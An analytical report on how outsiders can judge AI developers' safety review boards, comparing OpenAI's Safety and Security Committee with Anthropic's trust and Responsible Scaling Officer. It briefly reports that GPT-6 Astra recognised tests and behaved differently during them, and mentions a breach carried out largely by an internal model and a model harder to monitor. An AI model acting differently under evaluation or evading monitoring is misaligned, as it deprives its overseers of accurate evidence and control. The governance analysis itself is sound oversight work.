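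People in the older industries also know more about how things fail. Aircraft engineers can draw on a century of crashes, and a submarine inspector knows what a bad weld looks like. Bank risk officers before 2008 were more like AI safety teams, since many of the mortgage securities were new and senior managers didn't understand how much they stood to lose. Strong risk officers still seem to have helped, which is mildly encouraging.

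Companies sometimes cheat on inspections, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less until it was over. An AI model might also recognise a test and behave differently during it, without anyone at the company intending this, and GPT-6 Astra has already shown the ability to do so in OpenAI's tests. An inspector would then need to check both the developer's honesty and whether the model had behaved normally during the tests.

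The nuclear example is harder for AI developers to copy because they compete for the same customers and guard their methods. Reactor operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions and gained from sharing what they knew. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a shared code, which was one reason the chemical association relied on gentle pressure.

In other respects, AI developers are closer to nuclear operators than to chemical companies. Only a handful of them build the most capable models, so a regulator or an industry body could know each one well. They also share a reputation. Nuclear executives realised after Three Mile Island that an accident at any plant would damage all of them, and the reaction to the Hugging Face breach suggests that the same is true of AI. That gives developers a reason to police one another, but Responsible Care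 showed that companies can protect a shared reputation without reducing the harm.

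## How can an outsider assess a particular review board?

Regulators, journalists and job applicants can rarely sit in on a review board's meetings, but they can ask the company for the board's charter, its budget and a record of its objections. Such documents can show signs of the conditions that seem to have helped in other industries, such as outside enforcement and direct access to the top of the organisation. A refusal to provide them can also be informative.

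### Nine questions

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the choices a company faces when it sets up such a board, from its legal structure to the number of members who must be present for a vote. The paper concludes that no single design suits every company, so it offers options rather than a checklist. It also explains what makes a board stronger or weaker, and most of the questions below are based on those explanations.

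| Question | Document that would answer it | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the members? | Charter or bylaws | The managers under review can remove a member over a decision |
| Does the board have its own staff and budget? | Multi-year budget; list of staff who report to the board | Part-time members rely on whatever help management lends them |
| Does it see raw results? | Rules on access; log of what it requested and received | It sees only management's summaries |
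| When does it review a model? | Dated agendas, next to the launch plan | It first meets after the company has committed to a date or begun using the model |
| What falls within its scope? | Definition of the decisions it reviews; list of models | Models used only inside the company escape review, or management decides case by case |
| Can it stop a decision? | The contract or resolution, including any right to override | Management can go ahead after an objection |
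| Can it publish its views? | Charter clause on publication | The company can edit or withhold everything |
| Does it protect dissenters? | Reporting procedure; rules on retaliation | A complaint goes to the manager it concerns |
| Has it used its powers? | Yearly counts of reviews, objections and outcomes | The company won't disclose whether the board has ever objected |

For each condition, an outsider may find that the board meets it, that the board fails it, or that the document needed to tell isn't public. In the third case, the outsider should neither count the condition as failed nor give the company credit for meeting it.

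It matters who appoints a board's members because a company can change the board's views by changing its members. Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if it chooses its own later members, and that nobody should be able to remove a member over the substance of a decision. Money gives a company similar leverage. Meta funds its Oversight Board several years ahead through a trust, and the board has about $20 million a year to spend. Axon paid each member of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, and the board had only two official meetings a year.

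A company can also mislead a board without lying, for example by burying an important result in a long document. Schuett and colleagues therefore advise boards to cross-check several sources, and expect the most objective information to come from outside reviewers and internal auditors. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) calls internal auditors the "third line", after the staff who build and run a product and the risk specialists. The auditors check whether the whole arrangement works and report to the board of directors. Schuett warns that senior management can capture the auditors too, and that auditors will find only the weaknesses they can recognise.

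Some rules that look like formalities can disable a board. If it can meet only when the company calls a meeting, it can't respond to an emergency. If it needs a very large majority to object, it may never do so. The board's legal structure also affects its power. According to Schuett and colleagues, a company can bind itself by contract to a board that is a separate legal entity, but would find this very difficult with a group of its own employees. Even with a contract, the company can still ignore the board, though it would then be liable.

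The nine conditions depend on one another, so counting how many a board meets would be misleading. Suppose a company's engineers come across 20 serious flaws over several years. Its review board has a veto that nobody can override, but hears about only 30% of the flaws and recognises half of those as serious. It can therefore act on three of the 20. A stronger veto wouldn't help, whereas doubling the share of flaws the board hears about would raise the number to six.

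### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has become more independent since the company created it in May 2024. Fortune (2024) pointed out at the time that Sam Altman's place on it could attract scrutiny, since he ran the company whose safety it would examine. The other directors on the committee were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Bret Taylor, who chairs the board. By September, Altman and Taylor had left it. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was the new chair, and the members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command.

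The committee gained legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still controls the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and agreed not to oppose it if certain conditions were met. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places the committee in the nonprofit and requires a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quotes Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, who expected the committee to have a "pretty active role".

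In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) reports Kolter's view that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The more important change may be that someone outside the company can now defend those powers. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before materially changing them, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute over the agreement.

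On paper, the committee has a veto. Its structure resembles the one Schuett and colleagues consider best for making decisions binding, a separate entity with a contract. But neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution defining the committee's authority is public. OpenAI's 2024 announcement gave the power to delay a launch to the committee "along with the full board", and an outsider can't check whether the contract lets the committee act alone.

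Appointment is more doubtful, because the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics who regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, that board had ten directors in early September 2026, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. So although the nonprofit controls the company, largely the same people run both. The group also counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. By this measure the committee was more independent than the board that oversees it, because only one of the six, D'Angelo, was a member. He runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer.

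The attorneys general of Delaware and California both wanted less overlap between the boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its company. Delaware's terms, described in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), require at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year. California's agreement requires "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit), in addition to the chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

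### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026, about seven weeks before that deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He can attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

The appointment seems to meet Delaware's requirement. Whether it meets California's depends on the word "current". Christiano qualifies if it means a director at the time of the deadline, but if it means a director when OpenAI signed the agreement in October 2025, one of the directors from that time would have to leave the company's board. The second reading would reduce the overlap more, but the wording allows the first.

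The committee now has a member who can question technical staff in detail and is free to criticize their answers. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

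His other roles make his independence harder to judge. He is also an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. To avoid a conflict, he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there, so the government loses some of his judgement while OpenAI gains it. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, where he served until 2024. Few people have the expertise to serve on these bodies, so the same ones keep appearing, which makes an outside view harder to find. The foundation didn't state in its announcement whether he holds OpenAI shares. An assessor should ask this about every member.

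Christiano's statement appeared six days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so he can't take credit or blame for that decision as a committee member. He had joined by the time OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of the month. But ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes an explanation from Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, and doesn't mention the committee.

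### What the committee can see

The committee's weakest point is probably its staffing. Its members have other jobs, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. Taylor testified in the Musk trial in May that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and that the nonprofit was a grantmaking organisation.

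OpenAI has less excuse for this than most companies would. The California agreement requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The nonprofit also planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, and ten specialists at $1 million a year each would cost 1% of that. The committee may have help that OpenAI hasn't announced. If it doesn't, a lack of demand is a more likely cause than a lack of money or legal power.

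Access to raw results is also uncertain. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information the company regularly gives that board, plus anything further it gives the board about safety. These terms keep him as informed as the company's directors, but they may all know too little. If nobody told the directors about the warning signs that staff saw in May and June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, Kolter had no right under these terms to hear about them either. By September, OpenAI hadn't disclosed whether the committee knew of them in time.

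The Hugging Face breach also exposes a gap in the committee's scope. The model behind most of the attack was an internal one that OpenAI never planned to release, so a power to halt releases wouldn't have stopped it. The approval right might have, because it extends to the company's safety practices in developing models. Whether it covers a decision to restart a test depends on how the unpublished contract defines "safety and security". The committee's remit is very broad in subject matter, though. Kolter told O'Brien that it covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and the effect of chatbots on people's mental health, so the committee could consider harms that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves out.

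Timing raises a similar problem. OpenAI promised in 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and Kolter has described asking for data before a "final review". A review at that stage is early enough to stop a launch, but a dangerous agent may already have access to the company's own systems by then. No public evidence shows that the committee regularly examines a model before training resumes or before staff start using it.

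The committee has no known right to publish. The company has to issue a public report on its mission every year, but the agreement doesn't require the report to include what the committee asked for or whether the committee got it. The agreement also doesn't cover employees who bring concerns to the committee. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed wrote to its review bodies afterward. A current employee would want to know whether the committee accepts complaints directly and who else would learn of them.

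### How often it has objected

In November 2025, O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer, saying its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he had to answer under oath in the Musk trial. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and its requests for information before the final review had held up a model "many other times". He testified that the company hadn't pushed back.

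This is the best public evidence that the committee does anything, and it counts for more because it is sworn testimony about specific events. Both delays came before the summer of 2026, so they are separate from the delay of Astra. But Kolter did not say in his answer which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what changed in the meantime. The lack of pushback could mean either that management respects the committee or that the committee asked only for things management was willing to give.

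There is less on record about Astra. If the approval right applies to releases, the committee must have approved the model or at least not blocked it. But OpenAI's seven-point safety overview, published on the day of the launch, doesn't mention the committee. OpenAI had accepted a model that was harder to monitor than its predecessor. An outsider would want to know whether any committee member questioned that decision, and OpenAI could answer without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

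### Anthropic's trust and its responsible officer

Anthropic splits the work differently, between the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is at some distance from daily decisions, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is directly involved in them.

The trust does well on how its members are appointed. Anthropic said in 2023 that trustees would have no financial stake and would choose their own successors. But it also said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This limit matters more as Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public, because the new shareholders may care less about the trust's purpose than the early ones did. An assessor would need to know the exact majority required and whose votes count towards it.

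The trust has used its power to elect directors, for instance by putting Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings on the board in 2025. But the directors it elects don't have to vote as the trustees wish, and they owe legal duties to the company. To stop a launch, the trustees would have to persuade the directors, who would then have to overrule or replace the chief executive. The co-founders' majority on some other votes, described in Anthropic's 2026 stock-market filing, also limits the trust.

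The trust has something closer to a veto in marginal-risk cases, which require its approval. Because Anthropic decides whether to argue from marginal risk, the trustees should at least see a draft early enough to dispute how the company has classified the danger.

The trust relies for information on briefings and on its right to request an outside review of a risk report. This right is valuable to part-time trustees, who can't check hundreds of pages of technical claims themselves. They didn't use it for the August report, perhaps because they thought METR's voluntary reviews made another one unnecessary. If so, they could have said that publicly. Outsiders know less about the trust's staff, budget and internal records than about its votes.

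The Responsible Scaling Officer has nearly the opposite strengths. The officer shared decisions with the chief executive before Claude Opus 4 launched, and an executive in that position can presumably look at raw test results and talk to the people who produced them. Under the 2024 version of the policy, employees could report possible breaches to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer could go to directors.

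But the officer isn't independent of management. Sam McCandlish, who is in charge of the policy, is one of the seven co-founders, so he belongs to the group whose votes control part of the company. He also defended Anthropic's redactions to METR's November study. His standing probably gives him more influence over Dario Amodei than a hired compliance officer would have. He also has more to lose from a long delay. In Schuett's model, he is a senior risk specialist, and someone else has to do the auditor's job.

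### The two companies side by side

| Question | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust | Anthropic's responsible officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Partly met: the nonprofit's board is in charge, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board | Mostly met: trustees choose successors, though shareholders can change the terms | Failed: a co-founder within management |
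| Staff and budget | Unshown: a right to resources, but no known staff | Unshown | Partly met: company staff, whom management controls |
| Raw results | Partly met: the chair gets what the company's directors get | Partly met: briefings, and a right to request outside review | Probably met |
| Timing | Met for major releases; unshown for training and internal use | Met where its approval is necessary; otherwise unshown | Met for Claude Opus 4 |
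| Scope | Broad, but with an unpublished definition | Mainly catastrophic risk; approval only in marginal-risk cases | Dangers that the scaling policy covers |
| Veto | Met on paper | Met in marginal-risk cases; otherwise only through the directors | Shared with the chief executive in 2025 |
| Publication | Failed: no known right | Partly met: can request a review but has no known right to publish | Failed: speaks for the company |
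| Protection for dissenters | Unshown | Unshown | Partly met: an anonymous channel in the 2024 policy |
| Record of use | Two formal delays by May 2026, with no details | Has elected directors; no known refusal | Stricter safeguards in May 2025 |

OpenAI's arrangement is better if the concern is a launch next month, because a committee that can halt a release is more useful then than a trust that can replace directors. Anthropic's is better if the concern is that management will gradually care less about safety, since the people who choose the directors don't profit from the company's growth. Neither company has shown that a part-time body has enough staff to notice a problem that management has missed or played down.

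Anthropic's arrangement would be much stronger if the trustees reliably learned what the officer knows. An outsider can't currently tell whether the trustees' briefings include the officer's doubts or only the decision. OpenAI has a comparable gap between its Safety Advisory Group, which reads the test reports, and the committee. In both companies, the most independent overseers rely on information from the people who know most about a model, and those people work for management.

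### Objections to the test

One objection is that a company can grant powers that nobody uses. Schuett and colleagues accept this and write that most of a board's value depends on its members' willingness and ability to pursue its mission. The nonprofit's right to demand staff from OpenAI may already be one such power. A charter also can't show whether a member will keep asking questions when everyone else wants to launch. Christiano's appointment could change the committee a great deal without any change to the agreement.

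An outsider can also underestimate a board, because some of its influence is informal. The committee's two formal delays understate its effect, because by Kolter's account its questions often delayed models too. A count of the board's objections would have missed Mira Murati's decision in 2023 to check whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Even the overlap between OpenAI's two boards may sometimes help, because directors who sit on both know the business, hear about plans early and can call the chief executive. Schuett and colleagues note the same trade-off, that internal boards find things out more easily but external ones can disagree more freely.

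The hardest objection to answer is that companies can design a board to pass the test. A company could give a board two junior employees and call them its staff, hold the review so early that the important results are not yet in, or pad the record with trivial objections that management is glad to accept. An assessor who took these at face value would repeat the mistake of the judges who deferred to employers' anti-discrimination policies.

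Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80% of effective boards and 50% of ineffective ones would pass the test. An observer who initially gives a board a 50% chance of being effective should raise that to about 62% if it passes and lower it to about 29% if it fails. Now suppose companies learn what the test rewards and, without anyone lying about a charter, 75% of ineffective boards pass. The test is then almost useless, because a pass raises the chance only to about 52% and a failure lowers it only to about 44%.

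An assessor can make this kind of gaming harder by choosing one decision without advance notice and tracing it through the records. For Astra, this would mean comparing the first launch plan with the final one, reading the test results as the committee received them, and finding out what the committee asked and what changed as a result. A company would find it much harder to invent months of consistent emails, drafts and test logs than to prepare an impressive charter.

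Tracing decisions is close to what internal auditors do. They can see confidential material that a journalist can't, which is why the board of directors, not management, needs to control them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers how to balance auditors' independence against the security of model secrets, and how often they should audit given the friction it causes. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra the month after GPT-6 Astra, so a yearly audit would have come too late for both. A small permanent team that samples decisions throughout the year would suit these companies better, although it might get too friendly with the people it audits.

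### What the companies could publish

The easiest remedy is to publish counts of objections and their outcomes after a delay. In mid-2027, for example, a company could report that its board had reviewed 16 models or major updates in 2026, approving nine unchanged, asking for more information about four, attaching conditions to two and formally delaying one. It would also say how long each delay lasted and whether management had rejected any request. By then, most of those models would be on sale or obsolete, so competitors would learn little from the figures.

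Confidentiality is a weak reason for a board to withhold the number of objections it has made. Kolter cited confidentiality in 2025 but gave the number of formal delays in open court in 2026, and no harm from the disclosure has come to light. The total number of reviews is as important as the number of objections, because two delays would suggest an active committee if it had conducted ten reviews but would be much harder to interpret if it had conducted a hundred.

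Published counts could also distort the board's behaviour. Members might raise pointless objections to look independent, or settle serious ones in private to spare the company embarrassment. The report should include questions that delayed a model without a formal objection, and someone outside management should check a sample of cases. The counts would still omit flaws that engineers fixed because they expected the board to object.

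Not For Private Gain recommends that OpenAI publish the contract and board resolution that give the committee its powers, along with figures for the committee's staff and funding. OpenAI could remove any details that would help an attacker and still show who can override the committee. It could also send reports of serious incidents straight to Kolter, instead of relying on the board to hear about them first. This would have been useful in June 2026 if the staff on call had recognised the incident as serious.

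California's attorney general could ask for better access too. His office can meet the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year and senior company staff every quarter, but the agreement doesn't provide for regular meetings with the Safety and Security Committee. The office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major corporate changes, such as a sale of control, but not a decision to release a dangerous model. Regular meetings with Kolter and a budget for experts on safety matters would let the state check whether the committee's veto works before a dispute reaches court.

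Anthropic's trustees could publish a short explanation whenever they decide not to request an outside review of a risk report. They could also commit to choosing some reports at random for outside review, so that a request wouldn't look like an accusation and management couldn't predict which report would get the closest scrutiny.

An auditor could also test either company's board directly, as American investigators did when they sent ethics boards a fake medical study. The auditor would slip an invented model with a serious but well-hidden flaw into the board's papers, and only one or two directors would know. If the board approved the model, the company would learn about the weakness in its review process before reviewers missed a similar flaw in a real model. Members might resent the trick, and it would take time they could spend on real models, so a company probably couldn't repeat it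 more than once every year or two.
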